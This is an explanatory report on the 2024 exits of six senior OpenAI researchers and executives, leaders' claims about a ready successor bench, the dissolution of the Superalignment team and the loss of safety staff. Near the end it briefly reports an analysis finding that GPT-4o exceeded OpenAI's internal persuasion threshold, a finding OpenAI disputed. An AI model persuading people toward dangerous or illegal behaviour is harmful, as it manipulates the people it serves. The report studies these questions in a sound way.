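# How OpenAI's leadership described the 2024 departures and the depth of its research bench

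## The 2024 departures and the first official replies

Six of the most senior technical people at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, left between May and September 2024: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, John Schulman, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders responded in posts on X, notes to staff, a letter to investors and interviews. By September they were saying that the company had a strong "bench".

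An organisation's bench is the people who can take over when a senior person leaves. Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, meant a leadership bench, the people ready to fill executive posts. A research bench is the wider group of researchers who can carry on the technical work, whoever holds the titles. Safety researchers need to be counted separately, because a lab may have hundreds of people who can make a model more capable and far fewer who work on keeping it under control.

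The six had different jobs, some of which correspond to stages in making a large language model. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn that raw model into a useful assistant through examples, feedback and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs). A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, about two weeks before the last three of the six left. Alignment, which Leike led, is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

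On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). Staff and investors revolted, and Altman returned five days later. Sutskever, who had by then said he regretted his part in the firing, gave up his board seat.

Altman's message to staff on returning, which OpenAI published, already contained a version of the bench argument. He wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me" and that, judged by the successors he had trained, he was doing better as a CEO than he had realised. He listed 17 of these leaders by first name, including Mira, Bob, Jan and John, who had all announced their exits within ten months. The list shows whom Altman had in mind when he first said the company could run without him, though it was part of a thank-you note written in a moment of relief and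 was hardly a succession plan.

### The six exits

| Person | Exit announced | Post held | Main work | Next employer | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 14 May 2024 | Co-founder and chief scientist | Deep learning research; co-led the Superalignment team | Safe Superintelligence (his own startup) | Jakub Pachocki |
| Jan Leike | 14 May 2024; reasons given 17 May | Head of alignment | Co-led the Superalignment team | Anthropic | John Schulman, for alignment research |
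| John Schulman | Early August 2024 | Co-founder; scientific lead for alignment from May | Helped create ChatGPT | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | None named in Altman's reply |
| Mira Murati | 25 September 2024 | Chief technology officer | Technical leadership; interim CEO in November 2023 | Thinking Machines Lab (founder) | No new technology chief named that day |
| Bob McGrew | 25 September 2024 | Chief research officer | Led the organisation that built the reasoning models | Arda, a manufacturing startup (co-founder) | Mark Chen, as senior vice president of research |
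| Barret Zoph | 25 September 2024 | Vice president of research, post-training | Post-training, including work on ChatGPT | Thinking Machines Lab (co-founder); OpenAI again from January to June 2026 | None named that day |

Most of them went on to compete with OpenAI. Sutskever's startup had raised $1 billion by the September exits, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*. Murati opened Thinking Machines Lab, an AI research company that builds its own models, with 20 former OpenAI employees, Sherwood News reported. She also hired Schulman from Anthropic, where he had spent five months. McGrew is the exception. His company, Arda, is meant to bring AI to manufacturing. It was seeking a valuation of $700 million, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*.

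OpenAI rehired Zoph in January 2026, along with two colleagues from Murati's startup. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Zoph came back to sell AI to businesses and left again five months later. TIC's en la Web's *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026) noted that OpenAI confirmed his exit and gave no official reason. Someone who left in 2024 could therefore still return, though Zoph did not return to his old research post.

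### Sutskever: a successor already in the job

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's exit and his replacement in one post, with both names in the headline. Altman's message to the company, reprinted there, opened with a tribute. He called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and a "guiding light" of the field (a phrase he had also used in November), and wrote that OpenAI "would not be what it is without him". Altman went further in an interview for The New York Times' *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist and Co-Founder Is Leaving the Company*, saying that OpenAI "would not exist without him".

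Altman wrote that Sutskever's successor, Jakub Pachocki, is "also easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". He had used the same words for Sutskever a few lines earlier, which put the two men level. Altman said he was "very confident" that Pachocki would lead the company to rapid and safe progress, although according to later press accounts, OpenAI's leaders were also privately trying to bring Sutskever back.

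Pachocki's record is better evidence than praise like this. The company was promoting someone who had run its largest projects. He had led research at OpenAI since 2017, had been director of research, and had headed the development of GPT-4, the company's main model of 2023, and of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. He had also done basic research on large-scale reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models that followed.

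Pachocki had also, in effect, been doing the job for six months. The New York Times reported that Sutskever stayed on the payroll after November 2023 but never returned to work, and Moon (2024), in *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, relayed reports that Pachocki had taken over his responsibilities after the failed ouster. Altman's confidence is therefore more reasonable than it looks on the page, because he had already watched Pachocki do the work, and GPT-4o, the company's new flagship model, had come out the day before the May announcement.

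GPT-4o is weaker evidence of a clean handover than the timing suggests, though. Commenters under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a log an online forum member kept during the week of the exits, pointed out that OpenAI's credits for the model listed Sutskever under "additional leadership". One commenter thought the research behind the model went back years. If so, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, drew on work from before the crisis, and Pachocki's six months as acting chief scientist could account for only part of it.

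Sutskever endorsed the arrangement. In his farewell post, quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Stepping Down*, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" and praised Pachocki's "excellent research leadership". His endorsement carries some weight because he had voted to remove Altman and had no obvious need to flatter. However, it is weaker evidence because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time included a clause that let the company take back a former employee's vested equity for criticising it. Altman later said that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it.

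In his message, Altman named Sutskever's successor as chief scientist but did not say who would run the Superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike had led together.

### Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had set up that team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and had publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Leike left within hours of Sutskever. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that his first statement was just "I resigned."

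Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the charge the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

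Half a dozen people familiar with the team backed him on that last point, telling Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got anything close to the promised share. Nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and the bulk at the end. When the team asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, leaders routinely refused. Five sources said that access got worse after the November crisis, while one said it had been a problem from the start. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, so the exact shortfall remains unknown.

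Kahn reported that McGrew was the executive who passed on the refusals and that Murati had a part in the decisions, so two of the September leavers were on the other side of Leike's dispute. The six were therefore not one group with one grievance. Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing inside the company to win arguments over computing power. A company can quickly appoint a good scientist to a vacant post, but the new leader will need longer to gain that kind of standing. Some reports said Sutskever was still co-leading the team from a distance after November, which Kahn's sources denied.

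After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. The team had lasted less than a year. In December 2023 it had published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A commenter under the forum log counted four of that paper's twelve authors, including Sutskever and Leike, as having left by mid-May.

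Altman first replied to Leike on Friday 17 May in a short post on X. He thanked Leike, said he was sad to see him leave, agreed that there was a lot more to do, and promised a longer post. That post, signed by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appeared on Saturday 18 May. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces it in full.

After thanking Leike, the two made three points about OpenAI's strategy:

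1. OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI. It had called for international governance before that was popular and had helped found the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks.
2. It had been laying the foundations for safe deployment. Their example was GPT-4, where teams did a great deal of work before release and went on improving the model's behaviour and the monitoring of abuse afterwards.
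3. The future would be harder than the past, so safety work had to rise with the stakes of each new model. They cited the Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures OpenAI had adopted in 2023 for assessing severe risks.

In the rest of the post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they expected AI systems to start taking actions on behalf of users. They thought making this safe would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose output people cannot easily check. They were not sure when they would reach their own safety bar for releases, and accepted that reaching it might delay products.

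The post has some substance as a defence of policy. The remark about delays addresses the "shiny products" charge, and serious people share the emphasis on testing real systems. But Leike had complained about priorities and resources, and the post contains nothing about the 20% pledge, the refused requests or the decision to break up the team. He is also the only person named in it. Readers learn that there were "teams" and that safety research would continue, but not who would now do the work he had led. The verdict in the forum log, that the post "doesn't really say anything", is about right on staffing but too harsh on the defence of policy.

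OpenAI told Bloomberg that folding the superalignment team into its wider research would help it meet its safety goals, according to PYMNTS's summary of the Bloomberg report, *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Other safety groups remained, including a preparedness team for catastrophic risks, and Schulman would be scientific lead for alignment. Later in May, OpenAI also announced a new safety committee with Altman among its leaders, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

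### Schulman: the replacement leaves

Schulman was a strong choice on paper, as a co-founder who had been at OpenAI for almost nine years and had played a central part in launching ChatGPT. Bloomberg's report on his new role agrees with two other accounts. The Decoder wrote that he would take over Leike's role, and the forum log listed him as leading Superalignment, qualified with "it seems". OpenAI was dissolving the Superalignment team that same week, so he took over the research area without the group that Leike had run.

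Schulman announced his own exit in early August, less than three months later, and went to Anthropic, where Leike already was. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as saying he was leaving "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and to return to hands-on technical work. He also wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that he was confident his old teams would "continue to thrive without me". His statement was not a criticism of OpenAI like Leike's thread. Still, OpenAI had chosen him to lead its alignment research, and he left to concentrate on alignment at a competitor.

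Altman replied warmly, calling Schulman "a brilliant researcher, a deep thinker about product and society" and above all a great friend, but he did not say who would lead alignment next. Seven weeks later, on the day of the September exits, he announced a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam. Its task was to promote the company's stated mission, which was broader than Leike's technical programme. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026.

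OpenAI's leaders thanked all three men in their replies and assumed the work would continue. Of the three replies, only Altman's message about Sutskever named a successor, who had a long record and six months of practice. Leike disagreed with the company over how it used its computing power, and a new appointment could not have settled that. When Murati, McGrew and Zoph left in September, Altman's note to staff followed the Sutskever message in thanking those leaving and naming a successor, this time for McGrew.

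## Why OpenAI's leaders said successors were ready

The leaders' case began in November 2023, when Altman told staff that he judged his own record as CEO by the successors he had trained. In the same set of messages, sent by Altman and the new board chair, Bret Taylor, Altman wrote that OpenAI had come through the crisis without losing a single employee or customer.

That is good evidence of resilience but weaker evidence about succession, because the staff had revolted to get Altman back. The days without him tested their loyalty to him more than anyone's ability to run the company in his place.

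Altman's list of 17 names was also a poor guide to who would succeed whom. It ends with "and many more" but doesn't name Mark Chen, who became head of research ten months later. Altman mentioned Pachocki in a separate paragraph, as one of three "exceptional talents" who had rejoined to move the research forward. The list was of people who ran OpenAI, some of whom were also leading researchers, but Altman didn't describe the depth of the research staff below them.

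### The note of 25 September 2024

Altman first wrote of a "bench" in his note to staff on the day Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their exits. He posted the note on X himself, and Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces it in full beside the three farewell notes. Murati had told him that morning that she was leaving. He suggested that she had already prepared the company for her exit, writing that for the past year she had been "building out a strong bench of leaders that will continue our progress".

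Altman also wrote that the three executives leaving on the same day had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably", a line that Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) also quoted. He said that once Murati had decided, it made sense to announce the departures together so that they could all work on the handover. The farewell notes are consistent with this. Murati wanted time for her "own exploration", McGrew wanted a break after eight years, and Zoph called his exit a personal decision about his career. Zoph later helped Murati found her startup, but that does not show that they had planned it in September.

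Altman admitted that it was not natural for the change to be "so abrupt". He said Murati had told him that there was never a good time to leave, that a slower exit would have leaked, and that she wanted to go while OpenAI was on an upswing.

Altman's claim that successors were ready was strongest for McGrew's job. Chen would become senior vice president of research and lead the research organisation with Pachocki. Altman called this "our long-term succession plan for Bob someday" and said it was happening sooner than expected. He praised Chen's technical expertise and said Chen had learned to lead and manage over the past few years. McGrew described the same arrangement in his own note and said he had "great confidence in their leadership". He also promised to stay for two months to help, which is more practical support than the praise people usually give their successors when they leave.

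Six people would now report to Altman: Chen, Pachocki, Achiam, the security chief Matt Knight, and Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan, who led the applied side of the company. Only Chen and Achiam were taking on new work. Weil and Narayanan were keeping their roles, Pachocki had been chief scientist since May, and Knight was getting the title of chief information security officer for a job he had already done "for a long time".

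Nobody was taking over from Murati, though. The people on Altman's "strong bench" could go on running their own parts of OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had spent most of the past year or so on the non-technical parts of the company and would now spend most of his time on the technical and product parts. He would also use the shake-up to "flatten" the company's structure and promote a "new generation of leaders", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says Executive Departures Are Unrelated to Restructuring* (2024). A flatter company has fewer senior posts to fill, but this one would also depend more on Altman.

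The note doesn't name a successor for Zoph either. Zoph wrote that the post-training team had "many many talented leaders" and was in good hands. He had built the team from scratch with Schulman and others, so two of its founders had announced their exits within about two months.

### Staff, a conference audience and investors

On Thursday 26 September, OpenAI's leaders made their case three more times, with a different emphasis for each audience.

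Outsiders know about the staff meeting only through anonymous sources. Axios' *OpenAI execs aim to reassure staff after big departures* reported that it lasted half an hour and included questions, and that Murati's exit had caught employees off guard. Altman joined remotely from Italy, thanked Murati, who also spoke, and recognised Chen and Pachocki among the leaders the company was elevating. Friar said the company's funding round was "very oversubscribed and market-defining" and that investors were "wowed" by o1-preview, the first public version of o1. A person who attended told CNBC that Altman also denied he was about to receive a "giant equity stake". The meeting therefore also dealt with staff worries about what the company was becoming and who would profit from it.

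In Turin that day, Altman was mostly responding to some reports that linked the exits to a restructuring plan. Reuters had reported on Wednesday that OpenAI planned to turn its core business into a for-profit company that its nonprofit board would no longer control. "That's totally not true," he said on stage of the link, as Coulter, Piovaccari and Pollina reported in *OpenAI CEO denies exec departures linked to restructuring*. He said the board had been thinking about restructuring independently for almost a year. Bloomberg quoted him as saying the exits were "just about people being ready for new chapters in their lives".

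Altman then went further than he had in his note, which had said only that the remaining leaders would continue the company's progress. He said the change would "hopefully" be a great transition for everyone and that OpenAI "will be stronger for it, as we are for all our transitions". His remark about "all our transitions" is hard to reconcile with May, when OpenAI broke up Leike's team after he left. The most concrete benefit Altman offered was that he would work more closely with the technical staff.

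Friar emailed investors that night. CNBC saw the leaked email, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. She wrote that the company still had a "talented leadership bench" and that Chen would step into the research post. She described leaders like Weil and Narayanan as the "right people to keep pushing the boundaries of innovation".

OpenAI's CFO had strong reasons to sound calm. The company was raising $6.5 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, and she told investors the round would close by the following week. Business Insider's *OpenAI's CFO is trying to get the company's investors to keep calm* (2024) noted that she had joined only in June, so she had worked with the people she named for a few months at most. To her credit, she offered investors a series of calls with product and research leaders, which would let them judge some of the bench for themselves. Weil, one of the people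 she had named, spoke of a "great bench" about a week later.

Brockman, who was on leave, posted a tribute on X expressing "deep appreciation for what each of Barret, Bob, and Mira brought to OpenAI" and told a story about each. According to LatestLY's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Shares Message Over Departure of Mira Murati* (2024), he recalled working with Murati on the service that opened GPT-3 to outside developers, and with McGrew on a robotic hand. He was sad to see them go but happy for them, and thought the company had to move on.

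Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder and one of the 17 on Altman's 2023 list, was less careful. In a public post that Friday, which The Information quoted, he wrote that the exits had made him think of parents in the Middle Ages who lost six of their eight children and had to find joy in the two who survived. He added that Altman, "despite all his shortcomings and mistakes", had created an incredible organisation. The comparison is strange, but Zaremba did write of a "profound loss" while still backing the company. Altman and Friar had praised the people leaving without saying what OpenAI would be worse at without them.

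### The argument in steps

OpenAI's leaders argued that the company had chosen successors in advance, that those successors had already run its core projects, that turnover is normal in a fast-growing company, and that OpenAI was still producing results.

The claim that a successor was ready has held up well for research. Nobody outside OpenAI can check when Altman settled on Chen, but Chen became chief research officer and still held that post in June 2026, 21 months after taking over research, according to CEOInterviews' *Mark Chen*. The claim does not cover Murati's job or Zoph's, for which Altman named no successor in his note.

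Chen and Pachocki had led much of OpenAI's best-known work before they took charge of research. This experience is the strongest part of the case that they were ready, and Altman could have said more about it. According to Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, Chen had led the teams that created DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, developed Codex, its code-writing model, and gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images. He recalled in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he joined in 2018, when OpenAI had about 20 employees. Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4.

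Altman wrote that leadership changes are "a natural part of companies", especially ones that grow so quickly and demand so much of people. Later departures at other AI companies give his view some support. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Four co-founders left Murati's startup within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. OpenAI can also recruit from the same small pool as its rivals. Even so, Axios noted that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams, and that frequent exits can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

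Hiring from outside is also different from having successors already on staff. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Zoph along with two other former employees, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who would report to him, according to Fortune (2026).

Brockman handled the departure of the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August 2026 much as Altman had handled McGrew's. In one post, he thanked her for leading her organisation "through a formative period for the business" and explained why her successor was right for the next stage. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the successor this time was an outsider, Dali Rajic from the cybersecurity company Wiz. A source told Axios that the wave of exits around Dresser's was a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, so public thanks may not show how a company really rates the people who are leaving.

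When OpenAI's leaders cited results in September 2024, they meant o1. Friar cited it to staff, Murati called it part of a new era, and McGrew said there was "no better capstone" to his work. The model reflected well on OpenAI, but it was weak evidence that the successors were ready, because the people leaving had helped produce it. Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when the idea was very unpopular. By his account, the decision came before any of the six exits.

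By September 2025, Chen and Pachocki had more of their own work to point to. In a joint interview that month, a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, they described the past few years of reinforcement learning on language models as "perhaps the most exciting period in our research", with many new directions that all seemed to be working out. They were judging their own programme, so the models OpenAI has released are better evidence than their enthusiasm.

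### From leaders to researchers

Altman and Friar had claimed only that OpenAI had a bench of leaders. Even that bench was incomplete, because Altman's September note did not name anyone to the alignment research post that Schulman had left.

Zoph and McGrew, who were both leaving, came closest in September 2024 to making the further claim that OpenAI could lose researchers and carry on. Zoph did so in his remark about post-training, and McGrew in writing that he couldn't wait to see what "this team" would do next. Chen addressed the question in 2025, when Meta was hiring researchers away from OpenAI, and at first he did not sound confident.

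In a leaked Slack message obtained by Wired, Chen told employees on 28 June 2025 that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Ngo (2025), in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*, reported that Chen vowed to retain staff and adjust their pay. According to The Decoder, another leaked message advised employees to tell Meta to "back off" if it pressed them with offers that would soon expire. An executive warned that Meta would try to exploit a week when most of OpenAI was on break. Chen also complained that the company had become too focused on product cycles. He probably would not have written in this tone if he had thought these researchers were easy to replace, although he was also trying to make the remaining staff feel wanted.

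By December Chen was calmer. "The game is not to retain every single person in the org," he told Core Memory. The aim, he said, was to trust "this pipeline that we have for developing talent", work out who the key people were, and keep them. This first-hand statement is the clearest claim any of OpenAI's leaders made about a research bench, and it came more than a year after Altman's note. The claim is limited, though, because Chen still thought there were some researchers OpenAI needed to keep.

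The organisation's size helps his case. He described a research staff of about 500 people working on about 300 projects, which he and Pachocki reviewed and ranked every one to two months. A lab that large should be able to absorb many individual departures, especially if its leaders know which projects matter most.

But most of Chen's evidence was about people who had stayed. He said that before Meta hired anyone from OpenAI, it had tried to recruit half of his direct reports, and all of them had declined. OpenAI did not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar, he said, and people were happy to stay for much less. He had not heard anyone, even among those who left, say that Meta would get to AGI first. This suggests that OpenAI was good at keeping people, but it does not show that the company could replace them, and Chen's direct reports were senior staff in any case. Replacing top researchers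 would be hard for any lab. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*, cites an industry estimate that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can push the frontier on their own.

Chen's account of pre-training is more useful because he described building up a team. He said that he and Pachocki had spent the last half-year "supercharging" the work and "crafting a really superstar team around it", and that OpenAI could now compete with Google's new Gemini 3 model on pre-training. If he is right, the company could still build a first-rate team in a core area more than a year after the 2024 departures. But he also spoke of "building that muscle", which suggests that pre-training had needed attention. OpenAI may have lost strength there when people left, or it may have prioritized reasoning.

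## Why critics said the losses went deeper

In May 2024 Altman told staff he was "very confident" in Pachocki as the new chief scientist. Soon after, Murati and Brockman told Sutskever that OpenAI was in disarray and might collapse without him, as Seetharaman reported in *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (2024). They went to his home with cards and letters from employees urging him to return, and Altman visited as well. Sutskever indicated he was seriously considering returning, but Brockman then phoned to withdraw the offer. Executives had struggled to decide what Sutskever's new role would be and how he would work with other researchers, including Pachocki.

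The Wall Street Journal published this account two days after the September exits, based on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the company. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the paper that the company disagreed with "these characterizations" but declined to address most of the details. A source at OpenAI also disputed the report to Business Insider, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's "collapse" fears*.

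If the account is right, OpenAI's leaders were much less calm than they sounded, but they didn't necessarily doubt Pachocki. They worried that losing Sutskever and Leike would set off a larger exodus, and people might have followed Sutskever out even with a chief scientist who was fully able to run the research. Executives also let the deal fail partly because Pachocki already had the job, which would have been an unlikely choice if they had thought he couldn't do it.

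Their fear of further exits was reasonable. Before Schulman left in August, he told colleagues he was disappointed that OpenAI had failed to win Sutskever back and frustrated by conflicts inside the company, Seetharaman reported. Schulman gave neither reason in his public statement.

### Testimony from the Musk trial

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company over its move to a for-profit structure, and several of the people involved testified under oath. Asked in October 2025 why he had left, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He thought he had last spoken to Brockman about a year and a quarter earlier, around July 2024. That timing fits a phone call in the weeks after he resigned, but it doesn't show what the two men discussed.

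Sutskever also testified at the trial itself in May 2026. An OpenAI lawyer said there that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since Altman's firing in 2023, despite attempts to repair the relationship, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. None of this confirms or contradicts the account of the pleas, which still rests on the Journal's unnamed sources.

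One part of the deposition makes the failed return easier to believe. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He had described this in a memo to the board before it fired Altman, so the question of how the two scientists should share authority was at least six months old when Sutskever resigned.

Sutskever also recalled that at a November 2023 meeting, executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Within days, Altman made the first version of the bench argument, writing that his leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him. It is hard to take both statements at face value, although the executives were bargaining for Altman's return and probably had in mind the employees who were threatening to quit.

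Murati's recorded testimony was harsher than anything she had said when she left. She accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She could still have trained good successors, as Altman said she had, but the friendly notes of September 2024 are a poor guide to how the two had worked together. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that OpenAI won the case and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict concerned the for-profit conversion and has no bearing on whether OpenAI could replace its scientists.

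### Who left and who stayed

At least four of the 17 people Altman listed in November 2023 had left by the end of 2024: Murati, McGrew, Leike and Schulman. All four had led research, alignment or the company's technology. Lilian Weng, also on the list, left and co-founded Murati's startup.

Most of the people known to have stayed longer worked outside research. Hannah Wong, the communications chief, left in early 2026, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was still there that July, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a round-up of departures in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Brad Lightcap, the longtime chief operating officer, announced his exit in August 2026. Zaremba, a researcher, is the main exception. Those who left early were therefore mostly the technical people on Altman's list, whom a research lab would find hardest to replace.

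Critics also pointed to how few founders remained. *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) reported that by late September 2024 only two of the 11 co-founders, Altman and Zaremba, were still working at OpenAI full-time, while Brockman was on leave. One former employee told Meyer and Goldman that OpenAI was "a different company" without Sutskever and "a very different company" without Brockman.

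Kwon answered that such "additions — and also subtractions" are common and that OpenAI attracts unusual attention. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted him, replied that startups do not commonly lose nearly their whole founding team, least of all when they are succeeding. Siegler also noted that five of the 11 had left in 2017 or 2018, long before ChatGPT, which weakens his point a little. Brockman came back after three months. The Information reported that he and two other co-founders were still at OpenAI in 2026, so the number of co-founders remaining has not fallen since Schulman left.

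Altman's second list, from September 2024, named the six people who would now report to him.

| Person | Role in September 2024 | Later moves | Still at OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Chen | Senior vice president of research | Became chief research officer | Yes, as of June 2026 |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | Same post | Yes, as of December 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer | Moved to OpenAI for Science in October 2025 | No, left in April 2026 |
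| Srinivas Narayanan | Engineering leader on the applied side | Became technology chief for business applications | No, announced his exit in April 2026 |
| Joshua Achiam | Head of mission alignment | Became chief futurist in early 2026 | No, left in July 2026 |
| Matt Knight | Chief information security officer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

At least three of the six have left, but the two who run research are not among them. The research leadership has held up better than critics might have expected in 2024, though the rest of the list has fared worse. Friar had told investors that leaders like Weil and Narayanan were the right people to keep pushing innovation forward. Both stayed for about 19 months after her letter, so she wasn't wrong at the time, but by the end Weil was running a team of about ten, which OpenAI then merged into its Codex group.

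### Researchers below the top

The executives' names show little about the people who worked for them. Seetharaman counted more than 20 researchers and executives who had quit in 2024 by late September. They were a very small share of OpenAI's staff, which had meanwhile grown from 770 to 1,700, but that share is a poor measure of the loss to research. Meyer and Goldman noted that many of the new employees had come from traditional technology companies, where they had worked in areas like sales and developer support. Hiring them did not strengthen the research bench. Palazzolo and Huang wrote in The Information the day after the September exits that OpenAI's "technical bench looks quite different than it did a year ago".

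OpenAI's job advertisements also lend some support to the critics' view. General research roles fell from 23% of its postings in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024, according to figures from the labour-data company Lightcast cited in OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening*. These are shares of advertised jobs, so OpenAI could still have been hiring more researchers than before if its total postings had grown enough. But the decline is consistent with the complaint of one former employee, by then at a rival, that people who like research "are being forced to do product". Some of this person's friends at OpenAI had recently asked about jobs.

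OpenAI's video generator, Sora, shows that having a successor ready below the executive level did not always protect the research. Tim Brooks, who led the project, left for Google DeepMind in October 2024. Bill Peebles, who had worked on Sora almost from the start, stayed as a leader of the team. But in 2026 the company lost interest in the work. It cut back on what it considered side projects and closed the Sora app, and Peebles left in April. In his farewell, he argued that a research lab can only thrive in the long term if it keeps exploring in different directions, 智东西 reported.

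Meta's hiring in 2025 put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI. Chen's alarmed message to staff that June shows how seriously OpenAI took it. Meta was reportedly offering packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). But Meta also hired a co-founder of Murati's startup and a co-founder of Sutskever's, so its success in hiring from OpenAI may reflect what it was willing to pay more than anything wrong with OpenAI. In April 2026 Meta also hired three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, but they worked on infrastructure and don't count towards the research bench.

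These figures count only departures, so they do not give a retention rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the people doing research at OpenAI on a given date were still there a year or two later. It would also help to know who left, since losing ten recent hires is very different from losing the ten people who understand how a training system works. The closest available figure is an estimate for a much smaller group, the staff working on AGI safety.

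### Safety staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) described this work as developing techniques to keep a future AGI system from posing catastrophic danger. Kokotajlo described the exits as people "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products, and he did not think they were coordinated.

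Kokotajlo's figure is a former insider's estimate. He had left in April and said he had resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company, according to Fortune (2024). However, Goldman named eight of the people who had left, including Schulman, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. If Kokotajlo counted those two, about ten of the roughly 14 people are named. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not give a different number.

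Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI also had other people working on the safety of its current models, and that August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. As a board member, Kolter could ask better questions about safety, but he couldn't do the work of a dozen researchers.

How much the departures matter depends partly on how seriously one takes AI's threat to humanity. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the safety community exaggerated that threat. Even if they were right, the departures were a loss, because researchers working on AGI safety had also developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models.

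Safety staff were already stretched before most of these people left. Seetharaman reported that they had only nine days to test GPT-4o in spring 2024, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. After the release, an analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and talk them into dangerous or illegal behaviour. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the method had inflated the result and that GPT-4o had been safe to release. The company may be right, but a team with more people or more time would have had a better chance of finding the flaw sooner.

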